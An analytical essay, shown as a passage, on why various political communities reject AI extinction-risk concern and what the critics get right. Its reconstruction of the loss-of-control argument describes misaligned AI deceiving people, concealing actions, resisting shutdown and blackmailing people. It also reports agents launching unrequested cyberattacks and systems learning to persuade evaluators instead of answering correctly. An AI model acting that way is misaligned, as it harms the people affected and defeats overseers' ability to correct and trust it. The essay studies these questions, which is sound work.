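# Why AI risk concern is rejected across political communities, and what the critics get right

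## What is AI risk concern, and what does it mean to reject it?

AI risk concern is the view that advanced artificial intelligence could do severe and lasting harm to humanity. Its strongest form is concern about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The most discussed route to such an outcome is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines this as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

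The AI safety field consists of the researchers, nonprofits, funders and company teams who work to prevent such harm. Many people on the left, in unions, in AI-ethics research and among libertarians reject the field's warning, though they do not all reject the same thing. Some think the danger is imaginary. Others doubt that the people who warn of it are sincere, think the warning does damage, or object to the laws it would lead to.

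### The loss-of-control argument

No single text is the authoritative statement of AI risk concern. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), founders of the automation company Mechanize, complained that the AI safety field offers no standard argument for a critic to answer. The closest they could find was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Jakub Kraus does not accept the book's conclusion, but his *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) reconstructs its argument much as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) does. The argument can be reduced to five steps.

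1. Companies grow AI systems and do not design them line by line. Engineers set up billions of numbers, called weights, which start out random. An automated procedure then nudges the weights after each output, according to whether they made the right answer more or less likely, and repeats this billions of times. The result works, but nobody can read the finished numbers and predict how the system will behave in conditions it has not met.
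2. Training a system to succeed makes it pursue goals. The word carries no claim about feelings. A chess engine defends its queen because doing so reliably helps it win, and only in that thin sense does it "want" to win. Companies also have a commercial reason to build systems that pursue goals, since customers will pay for software that finishes long tasks unsupervised.
3. The goals that emerge are not quite the ones the developers had in mind, because training rewards outward behaviour and shapes aims only indirectly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare natural selection. It favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and it did so by way of a taste for sugar; their descendants invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste and contains no energy. The field's term for the AI version is misalignment: a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend.
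4. A misaligned system gets further with its goal if nobody corrects it. It may therefore produce false information, conceal what it is doing or resist shutdown. None of this takes malice. People who clear a forest where orangutans live usually have nothing against orangutans.
5. If the system is capable enough, the people who try to correct it fail. It can copy itself in minutes, run far faster than a human brain and work around the clock, and it can reach the physical world by paying people, blackmailing them or hacking infrastructure. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, to kill everyone in this way as a side effect of pursuing something else.

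AI systems have already learned the wrong goals in small experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A large part of the dispute is over whether failures like these are evidence about far more capable systems.

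Yudkowsky and Soares are unusually confident in the argument. Kraus recounts that Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 percent chance of dying at the hands of AI. People in the field use the term p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Both men are alarmed, though their estimates are very different. Kraus thinks the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would actually win, and what people will do before one exists, but still concludes that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

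The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious still. It says that control can fail only if a system has the capabilities to undermine human oversight, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Some experts think loss of control could plausibly lead to extinction, while others think AI will never acquire the capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Concern about AI risk requires only a probability of disaster large enough to worry about, so a critic who refutes the certainty of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has not yet refuted the concern.

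Loss of control is a different danger from misuse. In misuse, the system obeys a user who intends harm, such as a criminal planning a cyberattack or a terrorist seeking a pathogen. In loss of control, the system does something that the people responsible for it do not want and cannot stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. The risk of losing control, he argues, depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

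Misuse and loss of control can overlap. A person could instruct a system to undermine human control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows for loss of control that starts when somebody deliberately releases a highly autonomous system. People can also lose control slowly and passively, by handing over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back. But the distinction still matters when weighing evidence. A thief using a chatbot to write malware shows that misuse is real, but not whether the chatbot has aims of its own.

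### Who gives the warning

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this worry in the early decades of computing, before there was an AI industry. Its best-known academic proponents today are the computer scientists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The nonprofits include MIRI, the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group PauseAI. Much of the money and many of the staff come through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most beneficial causes. Holly Elmore, for example, co-founded PauseAI's American arm. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, she discovered effective altruism at Harvard while doing a doctorate in evolutionary biology, and left her job to campaign on AI after ChatGPT appeared.

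People who build the technology also voice concern about its risks, which makes many outsiders suspicious. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that make frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

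The public statements began three years earlier, on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed it, including Bengio and Russell and, The Decoder reported, Elon Musk and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. The letter is broader than its reputation suggests. It covers propaganda and job automation as well as loss of control, and the first work in its notes is a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Bender and Gebru later became leading critics of the AI safety field.

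The second statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was a single sentence, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) dates to 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. More than 134,000 people have signed that call.

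The warnings of September 2026 came from inside the companies. A few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in public protest, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. He wrote this because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its own successors, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call the same day, 12 September. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

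People who warn about AI also reject one another's warnings. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei criticised "doomerism", by which he meant a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. In his September essay, he wrote that the idea of a pause made little sense in 2023.

### Who rejects it

AI ethics is the research and advocacy community that studies harms from AI systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), AI safety treats alignment as a problem of control, while AI ethics treats it as a problem of justice.

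Socialist critics think the danger of AI lies in who owns it and what the owners use it for. They worry less about developers losing control of AI than about the lack of democratic control over developers already.

Unions focus first on jobs, pay, workplace surveillance and having a say over new technology. They disagree with the AI safety field mostly about priorities, and they spend little time on the five steps.

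Libertarians fear what governments would do with power over AI more than they fear AI itself. Many also think the argument for extinction risk is bad. The reviewer in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* agrees, and argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers thought experiments and unexamined premises instead of evidence.

None of these communities is unanimous, and they overlap. Senator Bernie Sanders, probably the best-known socialist in American politics, is pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. The climate writer Bill McKibben signed the extinction statement. *AI and Its Discontents*, a June 2026 essay, is mostly about what AI does to schools, art, work and love, but it also finds the extinction argument very convincing. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) recommends that AI ethics and AI safety researchers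 work together on problems both fields share. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the same pair identified four ways in which researchers on the two sides deal with each other: confrontation, disengagement, separate coexistence and critical bridging.

### Four kinds of objection

Sorting critics by politics thus gets one only so far. It helps more to ask what an objection would establish if it were sound.

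Some critics, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, dispute the **truth** of AI risk claims, arguing that the danger is not real or that nobody has given good reason to believe in it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs Andreessen's case as two objections: claims of AI doom make no testable predictions, and they are contradictory because they describe a machine powerful enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following derails it.

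Other objections concern **motive**. Critics say that the people who warn about AI risk do not mean what they say, or that they profit from the warnings. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that a product that could cause extinction sounds very powerful, which helps companies preparing to sell shares.

Objections about **effect** hold that warning about AI risk does harm. The most common is that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from the harm that AI systems and companies already do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the Distraction Argument.

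Objections about **remedy** hold that the proposed rules serve the wrong people. After the September 2026 announcements, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He wrote that if they did not, everyone would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, or its largest firms, shapes the rules to serve its own interests.

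The table gives each community's usual emphasis, from which individual writers often depart.

| Community | Leans most on | Typical form | Often adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | Effect | Attention goes to forecasts while people suffer now | Truth, motive |
| Socialists | Truth | The danger is capitalism, and the machines are its instrument | Motive, remedy |
| Unions | Effect | Extinction crowds out jobs and workplace control | Remedy |
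| Libertarians | Remedy | Regulation entrenches large firms and the state | Truth |

A good objection of one kind does not establish an objection of another kind. If every executive who signed the 2023 extinction statement had done so to impress investors, their signatures would be worthless as evidence, but the five steps would be as strong or weak as before, because none of them relies on an executive's honesty. Serazio says explicitly that the risks can be real even if the warning is advertising. Sincerity does not make a warning correct either, and Hubinger may be completely sincere about his 10 percent estimate and still be wrong.

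The effects of a warning and the quality of the proposed remedy also don't settle whether the warning is true. A true warning can draw funding away from a civil-rights group, and a useful auditing law can result by accident from a false one. If the largest builder in a city writes the fire code to ruin its competitors, the code is bad, but fire is still a danger and the city needs a better code.

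The four kinds sometimes overlap. Most people cannot check the argument about misalignment and have to rely on those who can, so it is reasonable for them to consider those people's motives when deciding how much to trust them. Objections about effect and remedy usually depend on an unstated assumption about how likely the warning is to be true, so a critic who says that the warning does more harm than good has to address that likelihood. *Mind the Gap!* describes the Distraction Argument as a complaint about excessive focus on *low-probability* catastrophes. If the probability is low, the complaint has considerable force, but if Hubinger's figure is closer to the truth, money spent on preventing extinction is hardly a diversion, and a rule that would be absurd against an imaginary danger might be justified.

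## Why do many AI-ethics researchers oppose the AI safety field?

Like unions and socialists, AI-ethics researchers complain that concern about AI risk distracts from present harms. They also make two arguments that are more particular to them. The first is that describing AI as an agent with its own aims hides the people who decide how to use it. The second is that the AI safety field inherited its ideas from eugenics. Four researchers published the first argument and the beginnings of the second in a short statement in spring 2023.

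### The reply to the pause letter

The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. The title is a dig at language models, which they think string words together without understanding them. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She and Bender answered the letter on 31 March 2023 with their co-authors Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

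The researchers who criticised the letter calling for an AI pause agreed with parts of it. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them supporting several of its recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real media, which they had proposed themselves two years earlier. They objected to its "fearmongering and AI hype" about powerful digital minds. They wrote that such language deceives people into thinking there is a sentient being behind the product. They thought it came from the longtermism of the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they said the institute broadly favours a future in which enhanced "posthumans" colonise space and create trillions of digital people.

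Many AI-ethics researchers want regulation to address what people and companies are already doing with AI. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. A pause in training does none of this, because it applies to models that do not exist yet. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* makes the same point about two groups that a six-month pause would not have helped: artists whose work companies used without payment to build image generators, and workers who earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic content for ChatGPT.

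Other organisations made similar demands. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* endorsed DAIR's statement and asked the US government to put real enforcement power behind the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles the White House had published in October 2022. The AI Now Institute's *2023 Landscape* called for worker organising and other collective action as well as regulation, and recommended abandoning popular policies that leave the companies' power intact.

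The Future of Life Institute replied that it did care about present harms. Fox Business quotes its list, which includes discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power and damage to workers and the environment. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that citing a paper only implies endorsing the cited sentence. That is a reasonable account of what a citation means, but it does less to answer Mitchell's complaint, which was about priorities. She told journalists that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". The letter also asked for outside audits and stronger AI governance, but its main demand was the pause.

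### Who made the decision?

Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, develop the point about accountability at length in *The AI Con* (2025). They start from the word "AI", which they regard as a marketing term for at least five kinds of automation that have little in common technically: making decisions about things like bail and loans, classifying inputs such as faces, recommending films or products, transcribing and translating, and generating text and images. A chatbot's fluency makes it hard not to imagine a mind behind it, and when sellers call all these systems "AI", that impression spreads to the others. Someone who has enjoyed chatting with ChatGPT is then more willing to let "AI" decide who gets social benefits.

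Once people picture AI as a mind, they ask what it will do next and are less likely to ask who bought the system, for what purpose, and whether anyone checked it. For Bender and Hanna, p(doom) is the extreme case. They describe a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone in the room for their p(doom) and got answers from 0 to 90 percent. They call this language a "ruse" that keeps lawmakers busy with imaginary scenarios. They recommend saying "automation" instead and examining exactly what somebody is automating.

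They contrast the Senate forum with the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters in January 2020. Police had relied on a search of 49 million photographs, which matched his driving licence to a still from a surveillance video of a theft two years earlier. The detectives did not admit the mistake until Williams held the still up next to his own face.

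The algorithm only found a resemblance between Williams and the thief, and people turned it into a false accusation. In a collection of 49 million faces, it would be surprising not to find somebody who looked like the thief. A company sold the tool, a police department decided to use it, and detectives treated the result as good enough for an arrest without first comparing the thief's picture with Williams's face, as Williams himself did in the interview room.

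Three years later, in February 2023, the same police department arrested Porcha Woodruff for stealing a car, again after a facial-recognition match. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, although the thief in the footage was not visibly pregnant, and she began having contractions during her eleven hours in custody. She and Williams are both Black, as are most of the people known to have been harmed by such false matches. The rules that would have protected them are fairly obvious and require no theory of machine intelligence: police should not arrest anyone on a match alone, suspects should be told that police used the software, and someone should have to publish how often it is wrong and about whom.

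A larger, more recent example involves xAI, the company of Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter in 2023. Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026) reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, generated about 4.4 million images on X in nine days, nearly half of them containing sexualised imagery of women. Some were explicit fakes of real people. xAI's terms forbade violating anyone's privacy, but little seems to have stopped users from doing it. Human Rights Watch attributes the problem to a lack of meaningful safeguards rather than to a few deviant users.

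For cases like these the accountability argument seems clearly right. It is weaker as an objection to worrying about loss of control, because people can be responsible for an AI that has aims of its own, just as a dog's owner is liable when it bites someone. Most of what the AI safety field asks for would place duties on developers, such as audits, tests and limits on what they may train. In the case of the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents that alarmed Amodei, Bender and Hanna's approach rightly directs attention to the managers who gave the agents their access. But nobody had asked for the attacks, so one also needs to know why the agents carried them out and whether anyone could have stopped them. Liability works by penalizing people after the harm is done, which is not much use against the human extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

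The critics have a stronger case about how companies talk. A firm that says its model "went rogue" will probably get more sympathy than one that admits it released software without testing it properly. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's public writing, found that "safety" had largely replaced "ethics" in texts for broad audiences. When OpenAI's publications did use the language of ethics, it was often in headings, diagrams and references. Two of the three papers that used it most had outside co-authors.

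### TESCREAL and the link to eugenics

If technology develops along a natural path, it hardly matters what its builders believe. Gebru denies that there is such a path. In Tech Policy Press' *Through to Thriving* she says that what gets built depends on who gets the resources to carry out which vision. It then makes sense to ask what the people with the resources believe, and in 2024 she and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, published an answer. Gebru and Torres called it the TESCREAL bundle, after the initials of seven overlapping ideologies:

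- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to enhance themselves. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, mentions indefinitely long lives and new senses such as echolocation.
- Extropianism is an optimistic and mostly libertarian form of transhumanism from the late 1980s.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that machines will start to improve faster than humans can follow, together with the wish to bring this about safely.
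- Cosmism looks forward to humans merging with machines and spreading through space.
- Rationalism, in this context, means the community around Yudkowsky's writings and the website LessWrong. Its members try to reason more accurately, often by putting probabilities on their beliefs.
- Effective altruism is the movement behind much of the AI safety field.
- Longtermism holds that improving the far future is a moral priority of the first rank, since vastly more people could live then than are alive now.

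Transhumanism links the bundle to eugenics. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and governments acted on the idea. California sterilised more than 20,000 people under a law it repealed only in 1979, according to Seen & Unseen. The biologist Julian Huxley, an ardent eugenicist, named transhumanism in the 1950s. In 1962 he was still warning that civilisation was becoming "dysgenic", or making the human stock worse, and calling for new techniques of reproduction. Gebru and Torres see the bundle as a second wave of eugenics, with artificial intelligence as its most ambitious project of improvement.

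"The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, argues that the ideas behind artificial general intelligence (AGI) grew out of eugenics, and so racism, ableism, sexism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build it. It says the movement therefore produces systems that hurt marginalised groups and concentrate power, while its talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps it evade accountability. Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can write safety protocols.

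Transhumanists have an answer about the history of eugenics. *The New Eugenics of Transhumanism* (Lakshmanan, 2018) criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to shape the AI safety field, and two others whom Lakshmanan counts as "new" eugenicists. But the article also reports that they disavow the old eugenics and want individuals, not governments, to make the choices. This difference matters because states committed the worst crimes of the old eugenics. It does not answer the worry about ranking people by their supposed quality, which can happen without coercion.

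Even if Gebru and Torres are right about every link in the history, that would not make the extinction argument wrong. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also worked out the statistics of correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect racial discrimination in algorithms. His eugenics doesn't invalidate those statistics. The five steps of the loss-of-control argument include no claims about heredity or the worth of different humans. Origins matter more to outsiders who have been taking the AI safety field's word for the risk, and who might reasonably trust the field less after reading Gebru and Torres. But Hinton and Bengio came to the worry from mainstream computer science, and Turing had raised it before effective altruism existed.

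The bundle is also loose. Brennan asks whether the label is informative, which is a fair question because Gebru and Torres apply it to both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI development, and Marc Andreessen, who wants to press ahead. Gebru and Torres could reply that both men expect machine intelligence to decide humanity's future, and that this expectation has helped raise enormous sums to build it. That seems true of some of the companies, but it is a strange objection to people who campaign for a ban. Gebru and Torres's own recommendation comes close to the prohibition on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute wants.

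### Whose harm the field notices

The origin of a field's ideas may tell us more about what its members overlook. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) take up the TESCREAL argument and try to test a similar idea. They begin with two remarks from 2023. Tegmark, asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, said that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton said that being replaced by smarter machines was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Silva and Oduro then look at the leading AI companies' safety frameworks, the documents that set out which dangers oblige a company to act. Nearly all concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The two exceptions they found were Nvidia's, which covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

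Their main evidence comes from 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, which they had a language model classify by title and abstract. Of the 2,182 papers it classified as AI safety, 11 percent mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

Part of this result comes from how the papers were sorted. Silva and Oduro classify a paper on racial bias in a chatbot as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem, so few papers about race could have been classified as safety. They acknowledge the difficulty and offer the number of safety papers that mention race as a check that does not depend on the labels, but it does, because the labels determine which papers count as safety papers.

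Another of their findings is harder to dismiss. Several papers showed that toxicity filters, hate-speech classifiers and alignment training harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These are safety measures in the ordinary sense, yet the people who noticed the harm presented their work as ethics. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described the harm in the vocabulary of safety.

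Silva and Oduro attribute the safety papers' silence on race to the field's roots in eugenics. Their own figures suggest a more mundane explanation. Most of the researchers look like engineers measuring models, and papers of that sort tend to leave people out. Three topics account for 72 percent of the safety papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weak points) and alignment training. More than a third of the abstracts do not mention harm of any kind. Only 28 papers deal with scheming, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, and one would expect more from a field driven by an apocalyptic ideology. Silva and Oduro did not code ordinary machine-learning papers, so their data cannot show whether safety papers mention race less often than those do.

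### How far apart the two fields are

In an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) also concluded that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary safety engineering. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and followed up references from 11 influential papers, which gave them 383 papers on AI safety. They sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning models that fail on messy or unusual data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether a system will let people correct it. They concluded that treating AI safety as a project about extinction puts off people who would otherwise contribute.

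This usefully corrects the idea that everyone who works on AI safety is a longtermist, but it rebuts the critics less than it might seem to. The search terms included "robust", which brings in a lot of work that nobody had objected to. The review also left out, as it acknowledges, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people worried about extinction do much of their arguing.

*Mind the Gap!*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, provides better evidence on whether the two groups work together. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences and sorted the authors by the vocabulary of their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one group. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection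 is fragile. However, the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of that concentration has little to do with the divide. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used the vocabulary of both fields, which suggests that the communities are not isolated from each other, although a few keywords were enough to make an author count as mixed.

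Open hostility between the two fields is rare in print. For their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read 3,536 papers and score how seriously each one engaged with the other field. Only 32 set out to discredit the other side, 1.5 percent of the ethics papers and 0.3 percent of the safety papers. Another 95.4 percent of all the papers fell under "disengagement", which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define as a deliberate refusal to engage. That definition overstates what they measured, because someone who writes about error rates in face recognition without mentioning superintelligence is not refusing anything. Three quarters of the ethics papers never referred to AI safety. The researchers who oppose the AI safety field are prominent, but judging by these papers, most of their colleagues write about other subjects.

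Some leading figures never accepted that they had to choose between AI ethics and AI safety. Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the Biden White House, shared a 2023 statement on AI harms that Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind had signed. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Nelson added that a working group of experts she belonged to considered both present harms and uncertain future hazards urgent. *Whose Safety?* itself came out of a fellowship called Black in AI Safety & Ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose joint projects, including a systematic study of how the two fields' safeguards interfere with each other and who suffers when they do. Such a study could start with the filters that penalise African American English.

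## Why do many socialists say the danger is capitalism rather than machines?

AI-ethics researchers ask who decided to use a system, while socialists tend to ask what would have happened if that person had decided against it. A manager who turns down a cheap automated process may lose business to a competitor who buys it, and a laboratory that holds back a new model may lose its investors. If so, the pressure comes from the market, and putting more scrupulous people in charge would change little.

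The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies in competition set the pace of AI development. One that slows down alone loses money and staff to the others, whatever its executives believe about the risks.
2. The owners take the gains, although AI depends on writing, pictures and code that billions of people produced. Workers and the neighbours of data centres bear much of the cost.
3. AI therefore does not have to malfunction to do great damage. It only has to do what its owners want.
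4. Talk of rogue machines turns this question about ownership into a technical problem, which the same companies can then offer to solve.

In *AI is Capital*, the political theorist Jodi Dean (2026) argues that people who talk to a chatbot are talking to capital, a process of accumulation that no one directs, in which everyone produces the value and a few people keep it. Dean therefore sees fights over data centres as class struggle, "just like smashing the conveyor belts on the assembly line", and cites the journalist Karen Hao's figure that resistance stalled more than $100 billion worth of data centres in 2025. Fewer data centres make computing power scarcer and more expensive, and at a high enough price companies keep their human staff. Dean does not mention loss of control, but anyone who wants to slow the most advanced models should welcome the same shortage.

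Evgeny Morozov, who writes about technology and politics, argues that even a perfectly obedient machine would do harm. In *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he gives the name "A.G.I.-ism" to the belief that human-level AI is inevitable and, once engineers make it safe, good for everyone. He considers it a new form of neoliberalism, the doctrine that markets and private firms should run as much of society as possible. One of his examples is Uber, which offered implausibly cheap rides while investors covered the losses. Some passengers came to rely on it instead of buses and trains, and fares rose when the investors wanted a return. He expects AI companies to do the same with hospitals and welfare offices, subsidising the service at first and raising prices steeply once staff cannot manage without it.

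He also worries that AI will help people put up with problems that governments ought to fix. In 2017, for example, a technology venture in Chicago offered subway passengers rewards for travelling outside the rush hour, which was easier than finding the money for a better subway.

Morozov leaves the extinction question open, ending by saying that AGI "may or may not prove an existential threat". His reasons for keeping public services out of the hands of a few AI companies hold whether or not Yudkowsky is right. They are less useful against people who want to stop AGI altogether, because those people, like Morozov, do not think it is inevitable.

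Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer whose own work ended up in AI training data, argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI will gradually corrode liberal democracy by concentrating capital still further, even if it works as intended and no criminal misuses it. This forecast needs fewer assumptions about machines than the five steps of the loss-of-control argument. But it does not make loss of control any less likely, because a company could concentrate wealth for ten years and then lose control of its product.

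In September 2026 the Canadian podcaster Paris Marx responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic by also questioning AI companies' motives. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argues that stories of rogue agents win the companies press coverage and impress investors. But Coxon does not seem to be promoting the companies, since he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Marx also says that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. That may be true, but it depends on how likely extinction is.

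### Corporations as runaway machines

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known version of the argument in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017). The essay begins with a story Elon Musk liked to tell about an AI whose only task is to pick strawberries. It keeps improving itself and eventually destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang thought that a company that pursues growth regardless of the harm to people around it behaves much like this AI. He suspected that technology billionaires expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they behave that way themselves. Salon (2017) quotes the essay's best-remembered line, that Silicon Valley capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

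The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a fusion power station would resemble a star in many ways, yet nobody concludes that the stars are the real fusion power stations and that engineers will never build one. If anything, the stars show that fusion works. Similarly, if a corporation full of fairly decent people can pursue a crude target until it poisons a river, that is some evidence that a capable system with the wrong target would do damage too.

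Chiang's psychological explanation might account for why Musk finds the strawberry story convincing, but it cannot account for the worry about machines expressed by Alan Turing, who had no company to project onto them.

Corporations also differ from AI systems in a way that ought to worry socialists. Corporations consist of people, who can strike, resign, leak documents or testify in court. They work at human speed, and courts can fine them or break them up. Even so, governments have had great trouble getting oil and tobacco companies to behave. An AI system that pursued the wrong aim would have no employees who could refuse to go along. So if Chiang is right about corporations, he has described an easier, still unsolved version of the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

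### Would public ownership remove the risk?

Many people in the AI safety field already accept the first step of the socialist argument, that competition drives companies to take risks. When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres in March 2026, they could quote industry leaders in support. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders' office, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would back a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

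Competition explains why a company would rush to build a dangerous system, but not why the system would be dangerous. The agent that ran to the coin's old location would have done the same if a state laboratory had trained it.

Public ownership could still make it easier to stop developing AI. A company that automates a job keeps the savings, while the rest of society bears most of the danger. A government wants growth and military power, but it also has to worry about unrest, unemployment and the next election, so it has more reasons to hesitate. It might also be slower to spend vast sums on computing power, because officials don't get rich when the investment pays off.

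But the record of state-owned technology is not encouraging. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and a huge secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. Soviet managers had output targets to meet, superiors to please and a rival abroad.

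Competition with foreign rivals is probably the most serious difficulty for the claim that capitalism is the root of the danger. The AI Now Institute describes the US government, under both Biden and Trump, as "chief enabler" of the race to AGI, ready to use investment, executive authority and regulatory inaction to keep American firms ahead. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A president who believed this would presumably push AI laboratories to go faster even if the government owned them all.

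A socialist can answer that capitalism also produces the rivalry between states. *Speaking to capital*, a related post from Dean's account (jodi7768), treats AI as the link between the assault on workers, the damage to the climate and imperialism. This is partly right, since American chip and cloud companies gain from a contest with China. But the Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969, when both had abolished private capital, so planned economies can race too. Slowing AI development safely seems to require an agreement between governments, whether companies or ministries build the systems.

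### The left argues with itself

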